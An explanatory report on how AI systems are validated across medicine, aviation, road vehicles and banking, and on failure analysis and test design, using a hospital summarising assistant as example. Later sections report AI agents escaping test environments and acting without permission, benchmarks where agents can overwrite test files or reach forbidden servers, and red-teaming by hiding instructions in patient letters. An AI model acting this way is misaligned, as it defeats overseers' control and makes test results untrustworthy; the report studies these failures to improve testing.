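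One of EASA's examples is a landing aid that it studied with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020. A neural network finds the corners of the runway in a camera image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Under the concept paper, the applicant first defines the operating conditions, such as the range of distances, approach angles and light. It then shows that its images cover those conditions and are labelled correctly. The engineers measure the network's errors on images not used in training, and repeat the checks on the version that will run on the aircraft's computer. The applicant therefore traces requirements to data instead of to code.

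EASA's approach assumes that the network no longer learns after approval. If the company retrains it, that is a design change, and the company has to show again that the new version meets the requirements.

The main difficulty in validating the landing aid is that nobody can infer from the images tested how it will respond to all the others. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. This is misleading for the landing aid, because a frozen network can give the same output every time it receives the same image. EUROCAE's list of planned documents includes a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but nothing specifically on generative models.

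### Banking

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate possible losses. US regulators issued guidance on the risks of such models in 2011. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they wrote jointly and expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three activities. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the bank would examine whether the assumptions and data make sense, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change. The reviewers need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to force a change. If the bank buys the model, the vendor may withhold the code and the training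 data, but the bank should still validate the model.

In 2012, one of JPMorgan Chase's investment offices introduced a new model for estimating how much it could lose on its trades. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank's reviewers had approved the model after only limited back-testing (comparing its estimates with past results). The office later lost about $6 billion, although the model was only one of several causes. Banks already had the 2011 guidance, so the problem was how the bank carried out its review.

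The 2026 guidance gives banks considerable freedom. How often they revalidate a model depends partly on how often and how much they change it. If results fall outside the limits a bank has set, it may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it adds suitable controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

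The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must therefore sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

The OCC filled part of the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The notice announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the name that a September 2026 executive order gave to AI in general. In the framework, the OCC (2026) recommends judging a system by what could go wrong and how much authority it has, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*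 (2026), a bank may record what a system is and is not for, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review them. The framework also covers monitoring for rare events that could do serious harm, but sets no enforceable requirements.

### The four industries compared

| Industry | Main document in December 2026 | Evidence | Treatment of updates | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
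| Medicine (US) | FDA guidance on change plans, August 2025 | Tests against criteria that the FDA has reviewed | The maker may release changes that follow the approved plan | Alarm software in intensive care |
| Road vehicles | EU regulation 2022/1426; UN rules expected in force in January 2027; ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as standards | For the UN rules, a safety case with track, road and simulator tests, then reports from use | The maker returns to the authority if an update affects what it approved | Uber's crash in Tempe |
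| Aviation (Europe) | EASA concept paper, March 2024; ED-324 still a draft | Proof that the data cover the operating conditions, and tests on unseen data | The applicant must show again that a retrained network meets the requirements | Camera-based landing aid |
| Banking (US) | Interagency guidance, April 2026; OCC framework for generative AI, November 2026 | Review of assumptions, comparison with real outcomes, monitoring | The bank decides, according to the model's importance and the size of the change | JPMorgan's loss model |

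Medicine comes closest to setting a pass mark for the AI system itself, which the FDA does by reviewing one product and one type of change at a time. Other industries could use this method, but their regulators would need enough staff to read every plan. Bank guidance is the easiest to apply to a new model, but it gives outsiders the least to enforce.

### Whether these rules can extend to general-purpose AI

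All four industries validate a system for a limited use. The alarm software monitors patients in intensive care, and the landing aid looks for runways within a certain range of distances. The developer of a general-purpose model may prohibit some uses in its terms of service, but an unlimited number remain. The FDA's authority over a product also depends on what its maker intends it for, so a company that sells a chatbot for general conversation does not have to seek approval for it as a medical device merely because customers ask it about their symptoms.

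Each set of rules also makes someone responsible for the result, such as the device maker, the car maker or the bank. With a general-purpose model, the developer controls the model, but its customers decide how to use it. The bank guidance makes the customer responsible, which works tolerably if the customer can compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, but less well if the vendor changes the model without notice. A device maker that builds on another company's model could hardly follow a change control plan unless the vendor promised to keep the approved version available.

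Third, these industries have records of past failures. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, aviation authorities investigate accidents and near misses, and banks have decades of data on defaults. Developers of general-purpose models have records of enormous numbers of conversations, but they can rarely tell from a conversation whether the answer was right or what the user did with it. Even the clinicians in Unell and colleagues' study rated few of their AI assistant's answers. Records also lose value when a new model replaces the old one, because the new one may fail differently.

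A general-purpose model therefore has little of what these rules depend on, but a product built from it for one fixed task, such as the hospital's summarising assistant, can have all three. It makes sense to validate the model in a particular use, as the OCC's framework does.

This approach is harder to apply to an agent that takes on whatever task a user gives it. A bank cannot list those tasks in advance, but it can limit what the agent can do. An agent that can read account data but not move money may still give bad advice or leak information, but it cannot empty an account, whatever instructions it receives. If the limit works, the bank can rule out that harm without predicting the agent's behaviour.

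Validating each use separately would make every hospital and bank repeat much of the same work, and none would see a fault that affects all of them at once. The bank guidance recommends assessing the combined risk of models that share data, methods or assumptions, but only within a single bank. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, one bad update could cause failures in all of them on the same day, and their separate validations would not show how large the combined loss might be.

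## Listing the ways a system can fail before testing it

Uber's engineers could easily have staged a test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk if they had thought of it. Testers look for the failures on their list, so a team needs a way to make that list before designing tests. Safety engineers have several methods for this, including two that researchers have applied to AI. In one, a team goes through what each part of a system has to do, and in the other, the decisions that people and machines make.

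### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, first for military equipment and later in the Apollo programme. A team lists a system's functions and asks how each could fail. For each failure mode, it records the effect, the cause and anything that might catch the failure in time. It then scores severity, occurrence and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

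Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads a patient's hospital letters and drafts a one-page summary for the family doctor. A hospital doctor reads and signs each draft. Part of the team's table might look like this, with scores invented for the example:

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a drug allergy | Family doctor prescribes the drug and the patient has a severe reaction | Only one old letter mentions the allergy | Hospital doctor reads the draft | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
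| Gives the wrong date for a routine appointment | Patient misses the appointment | The letters contain several dates | Hospital doctor reads the draft; clinic sends a reminder | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| States a tentative diagnosis as certain | Patient receives unsuitable treatment | The model drops the word "possible" | Hospital doctor reads the draft | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |

The team would start with the missing allergy, because it scores 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 and the wrong date scores 4 × 8 × 5 = 160. If the hospital then added a program that copies allergies word for word, the team would score the missing allergy again. An occurrence of 1 would lower the product to 63.

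In *Enhancing safety*, an FMEA of radioactive drug treatments, a high detectability score means that an error is hard to detect. Some descriptions reverse this scale, including the one in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). A team that reversed the scale and still multiplied the scores would give low priority to the errors that are hardest to detect, so it should write on the form what a high score means.

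### Why the product can mislead

The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Occurrence ranks are even less proportional to what they measure. On a textbook scale reproduced by the University of Idaho, rank 3 means one failure in 25,000 events and rank 8 means one in five. At those rates, the assistant would leave out four allergies in 100,000 summaries and get 20,000 dates wrong. The wrong date is 5,000 times as common, but its occurrence score is less than three times as high.

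Whether four missing allergies are worse than 20,000 wrong dates depends on the harm to patients. The team should discuss that judgment openly, but multiplying the scores hides it. A small change in one score can also reverse the ranking. If one member persuades the others to give wrong dates a 6 for detectability instead of a 5, the product for wrong dates rises to 192 and exceeds the product for the missing allergy.

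Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why such small changes matter. Raising severity, the first factor, by one point adds 64 to a score of 3 × 8 × 8 but only 24 to a score of 8 × 3 × 8, although both start at 192. Very different failures can also get the same score. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a failure that can kill a customer (10 × 8 × 3) and a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) both score 240.

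The car industry no longer ranks failures by the product of their severity, occurrence and detection scores. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), the joint handbook of the German and American industry bodies replaces the product with an "action priority". Teams look up the combination of scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. A hospital can do something similar by keeping the three scores separate and looking at severity first.

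Better still, it can replace some of the guesses with counts. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, did this in a radiotherapy clinic where staff check every treatment plan twice. Over 2,358 plans, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two more. If both checks catch the same share *e* of the errors they meet, and there were *N* errors in total, then:

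- *N* × *e* = 8
- (*N* − 8) × *e* = 2

Solving these gives *e* = 75% and *N* ≈ 11, so about one error probably escaped both checks. The clinic's error rate was therefore about 0.5% of plans, and about 6% of errors went undetected. A professional body's expert panel had estimated these figures at about 0.15% and 2%.

The hospital could have two doctors check a sample of summaries in turn and make the same calculation. But the result would be too optimistic if both doctors tended to miss the same errors. This is a real danger with omissions, because nothing on the page shows what is missing.

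### What FMEA teams overlook

Shebl and colleagues also tested whether FMEA teams foresee the failures that occur. In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. A consultant who reviewed the lists noticed that they also left out failure to check for allergies.

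The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident. Still, it is worrying that experienced clinicians overlooked omissions, because AI summaries often contain them too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than inventions. In one serious invention, the summary described a patient's moderate heart valve disease as severe. People may find it easier to imagine a wrong statement than a missing one, so a team should go through each item a summary needs and ask what would happen without it.

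The list also depends on who writes it. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a study in which separate groups analysed the same process and disagreed about the failures and their severity. Published analyses of radiosurgery list from 86 to 409 failure modes, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. Differences in equipment and scope explain some of that range, but a long list is not necessarily complete.

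Language models can help extend the list. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) applied four models to radiotherapy planning software that experts had already analysed twice. The models proposed 190 failure modes. After removing duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions, the team kept 79 that the earlier analyses had missed. The models were much worse at setting priorities. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 when experts scored the same failures.

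The experts scored three failures highest: someone skips a check because the software seems to have done it, staff assume that a colleague is responsible, or nobody has the job of checking. All three can occur while the software works as intended. Two groups of users in South Africa found these failures plausible but said their own procedures made them unlikely.

### The same assistant analysed with STPA

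Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, starts from harm and works back through the people and machines that could prevent it. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid, such as injury to a patient. They then describe the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. For the hospital assistant, one hazard is that a family doctor prescribes from a summary that omits a patient's drug allergy.

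Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. The supplier updates the model, managers decide how much time doctors have to check each summary, the assistant drafts it, a hospital doctor signs it and the family doctor acts on it. The diagram also shows the information that should flow back, such as a family doctor's report of an error.

For each action in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

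| | A hospital doctor signs the summary | The hospital suspends the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The family doctor sees the patient without a summary | The assistant goes on omitting allergies after an omission has harmed someone |
| Someone takes it when they should not | The doctor signs a draft that lacks an allergy | Staff write every summary in a hurry because of a false alarm |
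| The timing or order is wrong | The doctor signs before the last letter arrives | The suspension comes weeks after the first report |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply | The assistant returns to use before anyone has found the cause |

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could come about. A doctor might sign a draft that omits an allergy because managers, who bought the assistant to save time, cut the time for checking from ten minutes to two. The doctor reads the page, finds that everything on it is true and signs. The doctor assumes that the software checks the allergy list, while the supplier assumes that the doctor does. A week later, the family doctor notices the omission and corrects the local record, but has no way to tell the hospital, so the next patient faces the same risk.

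The hospital can draw a requirement from each part of this story. It must name the person who compares allergies with the source letters, give family doctors somewhere to report errors, and, before shortening doctors' checking time, measure how many omissions they still catch.

The FMEA table listed the doctor's check only as an existing safeguard with a detectability score of 7. A careful FMEA team might have asked what could weaken the check, but the form does not require that question. This matters because human supervision of automated systems often fails. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) list reasons including overreliance on the machine, fatigue from long periods of watching, and skills that fade without practice.

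A team using FMEA goes through the summary's contents one by one, so it is more likely than a team using STPA to notice that the word "possible" might disappear from a diagnosis. An STPA analyst could easily put that error and the missing allergy under one heading, a faulty draft. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is. A hospital with time for both should use FMEA for the software and STPA for the arrangements around it.

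### Experience with both methods in AI

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA), spending about five minutes on each explanation and ten on discussion. The example for FMEA was a car tyre, and the one for STPA was a new surgical technique. The participants welcomed the structure because their own assessments relied heavily on brainstorming and varied from team to team. They found that FMEA gave little guidance on how people interact with a system. They thought STPA covered this better, but expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams.

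The practitioners interviewed also saw obstacles that neither method removes. Companies reward teams for launching products, which a risk assessment can delay. Several participants asked how to analyse a language model or image generator with no defined use. These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis. The interviews therefore show that practitioners would like such methods, but provide no evidence that the methods find more failures.

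Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and applied STPA to three systems, including a Dutch tool under development to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Officially, the tool only advises doctors, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alert, it in effect controls their decisions, and the analysts have to redraw the diagram. Rismani and colleagues also found that retraining or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than its users adjust their safeguards. Traditional STPA rarely has to consider this cause of harm because it assumes that a machine's abilities are fixed.

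Work on the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, is at an earlier stage. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that frontier companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside a company and identified organisational and human causes that the argument had not made explicit. That argument was a sketch, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence that STPA would improve on a company's full analysis. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

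Mylius defends STPA against two objections that companies and critics may raise: that it takes too long, and that it is subjective because it relies on judgment instead of probabilities. On the first, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in an online service. Correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A team can also limit the work by choosing one serious loss and following only the unsafe actions that could lead to it. On the second, Mylius argues that there is little data from which to calculate the probability of severe events without precedent. This is a fair defence of using STPA to find hazards, but it doesn't show how much risk remains.

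Language models are doing more of the analysis, so their own possible failures need to be analysed too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model helps to write safety analyses. The hazards include a model call that nobody logs, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that influences the results. A hospital that uses a language model to extend its list of failures should keep the instructions, the output and the model version so that someone else can check the work.

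### Taxonomies, incident records and red-teaming

Even a good team may know only its own part of the field. A taxonomy, or classified list of known failures, can help it identify failures it would otherwise miss. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen failures in products built on language models, including calling the wrong software tool and changes in behaviour between versions. The team should go through such a list and ask how each failure could occur in its own system. Calling the wrong tool may not apply to an assistant that only writes text, but it matters once the assistant can also send letters.

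*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) combines failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with a four-level taxonomy of failures. It applies this method to recent security tests in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and affected real systems. The agents found a way out (a technical failure), continued past the point where they should have stopped (an operating loop failure), acted on systems without permission (a conduct failure) and had too little supervision (a governance failure). A team that recorded only the technical failure would fix the escape route but leave the other three problems in place.

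Incident records show what has gone wrong elsewhere. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a report by Deloitte Australia for the government cited works that do not exist. A team can check its own system for similar failures, but Pan and colleagues warn against calculating rates from these records. Ten reported errors could come from a thousand conversations or a hundred million, and the reports rarely give the total. Failures that people notice are also more likely to be recorded. A customer given the wrong fare will complain, but a family doctor may never learn that a summary left something out.

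Red-teaming can find failures that nobody has reported yet. For the hospital assistant, the red team might mix letters from two patients with the same name, include two letters that disagree about an allergy, or hide an instruction to the model in a letter. The team should include doctors, who know which small errors would be dangerous, as well as security specialists, who know how to plant instructions. The team records the input, output and model version for each failure so that others can reproduce it and add it to the FMEA table.

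A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen by accident, because the attackers chose the input to cause it.

### Estimating what the list lacks

No method can name the failures that everyone has overlooked, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing devised a way to do this during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate uses the types that have appeared exactly once:

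share of further failures that will be of unseen types ≈ number of types seen once ÷ number of failures observed

Suppose the hospital checks a random sample of summaries against the letters and finds 120 failures. Some types of failure, such as missing doses, appear many times, while 18 types appear only once. The estimate is that about 15% of further failures (18 ÷ 120) will be of types the hospital has not yet seen.

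This works because the next failure is about as likely to be of a new type as a failure picked at random from the 120 is to be the only one of its type. Eighteen of the 120 are the only one of their type, and each would have surprised someone who had seen the other 119.

If the 120 failures came from 2,000 summaries, the hospital should expect about 60 failures in the next thousand, of which about nine, or 15%, would be of new types. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the true share of new types could easily be 10% or 20%. The estimate also doesn't show how many unseen types there are or how much harm they do, since the nine new failures could all be misspelt street names or could include a fatal dose.

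The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types. If it sorts every failure into omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations, it will soon have seen each type more than once, and the estimate will fall to zero. If it treats the omission of each drug as a separate type, the estimate will rise. The team should therefore fix its types before counting, and make them narrow enough that failures of the same type need the same remedy.

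### When testing does not resemble use

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the failures observed and those still to come arise independently under the same conditions. A random sample of ordinary summaries may come close to meeting this assumption, at least until the hospital opens a new department or the supplier changes the model. A newer model may also fail in ways that no earlier one did, which calls for a different kind of forecast. The estimate also uses only failures that the checkers recognised, so it leaves out any type they consistently miss.

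Red-teaming breaks the assumption, because testers learn from their results. Suppose one tester finds a trick and uses it to produce another 120 failures of a type already on the list. The hospital still has 18 types seen once, but now among 240 failures, so the estimate falls from 15% to 7.5% although nobody has learned anything about the unseen types. If a company instead pays testers only for the first report of each type, every type appears exactly once, and the estimate is 100% however thorough the search has been.

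Real attackers also adapt. When the supplier blocks hidden instructions in letters, an attacker may put them in a scanned image instead. The share of attacks that are new depends on what the supplier has blocked and how hard the attackers are trying, so it isn't stable enough to estimate from past attacks.

The hospital should therefore keep two records. The first holds the failures found in a random sample of ordinary summaries, and the Good-Turing estimate applies only to these. The second holds failures found by red-teamers or taken from incident reports and taxonomies. The hospital should add these to its list of failures but not calculate a rate from them.

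## Designing and running the tests

Suppose a hospital has listed the ways its AI assistant can fail when drafting a one-page summary from a patient's letters. It now wants to know how often a draft contains an error that could change the patient's treatment. The measured error rate depends on which letters the testers choose, what they count as an error, how they set up the model and who marks the drafts. A poor choice on any of these can produce a precise figure that is an unreliable estimate of the error rate for the hospital's own patients.

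### What the government guidance covers

Governments have recently published guidance on running such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores. The draft is for technical staff and covers the process from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in its *Best Practice*. The network's guidance is for outside evaluators and adds detail on how to find out what a model can do.

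NIST AI 200-2, the "TEVV-Athlon" draft, helps an organisation design an assessment for its own purposes. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages. The hospital would first state what it needs to know ("articulate and organize"), then decide what to measure and how ("define and construct"), run the tests ("apply and measure") and work out what the results support ("synthesize and interrogate"). In NIST's vocabulary, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A trial in which doctors correct drafts might serve as an Event, an automatic error checker as a Tool and omissions as a Block.

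Only the network's guidance is final. The UK's AI Security Institute announced in July that the guidance was complete, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Comments closed on 31 March for NIST AI 800-2 and on 6 October for NIST AI 200-2, but NIST does not appear to have issued either in final form by early December.

All three documents leave the organisation to decide what result is good enough. The network's guidance also excludes building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming and most of what is particular to agents, which the network plans to cover next. The guidance concentrates on what a model can do and leaves out how likely it is to behave in a certain way. This is a serious gap for the hospital, which knows the assistant can write a complete summary and wants to know how often it doesn't. The guidance also omits uplift studies,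 which measure how much a system improves people's ability to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft opened for comment in November, covers these.

### State the claim

Testers should first write down what they want to learn and which decision depends on it. AISI reports that INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises testers with limited resources to ask which results would change the next step. For example, the hospital can skip a test if it would buy the assistant whatever the result.

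The hospital might claim that, when the July version of the assistant summarises English letters about adult inpatients, at most 5% of drafts contain an error that could change treatment. This narrow claim is better than a broad one such as "safe for clinical use", because no single test could refute the broad claim, so passing one would not mean much. However, the narrow claim means the hospital has to test again before it extends the assistant to children, and a supplier would prefer the broad claim because one report could then serve every customer.

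The claim should also make clear whether it is about the model or the whole system. Testing the model alone is cheaper and makes it easier to compare suppliers. But the hospital's assistant also includes a search function that selects letters for the model to read. If the search misses the only letter that mentions an allergy, even a perfect model will leave the allergy out. Testers who give the model every letter would miss this failure, so the hospital should test the system as its doctors will use it.

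The network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before they start testing the model. Anyone can then compare the final report with the plan. If the plan called for a figure for all serious errors but the report gives one only for fabrications, the testers may have changed the claim to suit the result.

### Define what the test measures

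Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The hospital cannot measure "a safe summary" directly, so it has to choose something it can count, such as how many of a patient's current drugs appear in the draft.

Researchers who build benchmarks often do this poorly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the earliest from 2018 and the latest from 2024. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area:

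- About 22% did not define what they measured. Where there was a definition, it was contested in 48% of cases.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Some 12% took all their items from whatever data were easily available.
- Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

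Two people reviewed the same 46 papers and agreed only moderately, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Testers can check construct validity by comparing measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different tests of mathematical reasoning should give broadly similar results (convergent validity), and that their scores should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose the hospital measures completeness by counting the facts in each draft. If the count rises with the draft's length but doesn't match doctors' ratings of completeness, it is measuring length instead of completeness.

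A single overall score can hide the fact that one type of error has replaced another. A new version might invent less because it writes less, and therefore omit more. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a broad concept separately. For the hospital, these would include omissions, inventions and tentative diagnoses stated as certain.

### Choose or build the test items

A public benchmark is cheap and allows comparison with other people's results, but its items may have little to do with the intended use. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it would handle larger numbers. Similarly, a model that answers medical exam questions well may still miss a drug allergy mentioned somewhere in forty letters.

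Public items may also have entered the model's training data, which testers call contamination. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Testers can detect this when the model scores lower on new questions of the same kind, as happened with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Some authors put a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text, in their files so that others can detect whether a model has trained on them. But developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items reduces the risk substantially.

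NIST has started a programme that grades models on data that only NIST holds, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It begins with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Building its own test costs the hospital more, because doctors have to read the letters and record what each summary should contain. The test items would resemble actual use and would probably be new to the model. They stay new only if the supplier does not keep them for training, so the contract should forbid that.

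A random sample of recent patients may contain no case of a rare danger, such as two letters with conflicting information about an allergy. The hospital should add such cases but leave them out of the error rate, as with red-teaming.

### Fix the protocol

The protocol sets out how the testers will query the model and score its answers. The network advises scoring every model in the same way but allows the instructions to differ between models. Identical instructions show how models respond to the same request, but a model may do badly because the wording suits a competitor better. If the hospital would adapt the instructions to whichever model it bought, it should also adapt them in the test, with the same effort for each candidate.

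Providers can serve the same model with different limits on how much text it can read, or in a compressed form that performs worse. The hospital should therefore test through the provider it will use. If the scores fall well below published ones, the testers should check the set-up before attributing the gap to the model.

Another setting, temperature, controls how random the model's choice of words is. Even at a temperature of zero, the same letters can produce different drafts, for instance because of how the provider batches requests. Running each case several times shows how much the drafts vary, but it doesn't replace testing with more patients.

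The network recommends starting with small runs to catch mistakes before running the full test. Testers should keep the complete inputs and outputs, together with the model version, the provider and the settings. Without these records, nobody can later determine whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

### Draw out the model's best or typical performance

Testers can try to get the best performance out of a model or measure how it performs in normal use. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* accepts either approach, depending on the objective. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should look for its best performance, because an attacker would keep trying. A hospital should measure typical performance, with the instructions and time limits its doctors will have.

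The way testers combine repeated attempts can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 60% chance of writing an acceptable draft and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five drafts is acceptable is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. That figure is relevant if someone can easily pick out the good draft. A doctor who receives only one draft has a 60% chance of getting an acceptable one.

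Most tests require testers to adjust the instructions somewhat, and testers who do this on the same items they use for the reported result will overstate it. The network regards this as one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with nobody looking at the final items until tuning is finished. If the score is much higher on the tuning items than on the final ones, the testers have probably fitted the instructions to the tuning items.

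These percentages are only a starting point. With 500 items, a 25% share would leave the hospital 125 for the final evaluation, doubling the margin of error compared with using all 500. A hospital that will make only a few changes to the supplier's instructions can tune on 50 items and keep the rest for the final evaluation. All the letters about one patient should stay in the same part, or tuning may reveal facts that the final evaluation is supposed to test.

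### Look for ways to pass without doing the task

Agents are harder to test than systems that only answer questions, because they act in an environment, such as a copy of a website, and the benchmark has to score the result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete the task only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the scoring should record success only if the agent completed the task (outcome validity).

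They drew up a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. Some of the faults were large:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Serve customers of an airline or a shop | On tasks with no permissible solution, doing nothing counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks |
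| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | The share of correct code appears about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Operate a web browser | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

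These results describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and the maintainers may have fixed them since. Zhu and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly for their popularity, so the counts don't represent all agent benchmarks, but they do show that popular benchmarks can be flawed. On τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, the agent that did nothing scored higher than one built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

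The researchers then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. This overstated the success rate by about 33 percentage points. The researchers found another fault after agents passed one task in every trial run. The agents were contacting a forbidden server directly instead of making the website do it.

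Suspiciously good results are one sign of a shortcut. Consistent failure on tasks that seem easy can mean that the tasks are impossible. The network also warns that models may search for answers online or disable a check, and it recommends isolating the test environment. Isolation also protects outsiders from escapes like those that Pan and colleagues analysed.

The hospital can look for shortcuts in the grading by submitting drafts whose quality it already knows. A blank page would get full marks from a grader that checks only for invented details, as would a copy of all the letters from a grader that checks only for omissions. If either gets a good overall score, the hospital should fix the grading before testing the assistant.

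### Check the grader

Doctors can judge whether an error is dangerous, but their time is expensive and they sometimes disagree. A program that looks for an exact match is cheap and consistent, but might reject "allergic to penicillin" because the answer key lists "penicillin allergy". A language model can match phrases that mean the same thing and grade thousands of drafts, but it also makes mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that the model used as a judge marked an empty reply as correct on tasks where the expected answer was "N/A".

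The network therefore recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample. The hospital can then correct the result for the grader's errors. Suppose that an automatic grader flags 6% of 1,000 drafts as containing a serious error. Doctors have found that it catches 80% of drafts with such errors and clears 97% of good ones. If *p* is the true failure rate, the flags consist of 80% of the failures and 3% of the good drafts:

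0.06 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.03 × (1 − *p*)

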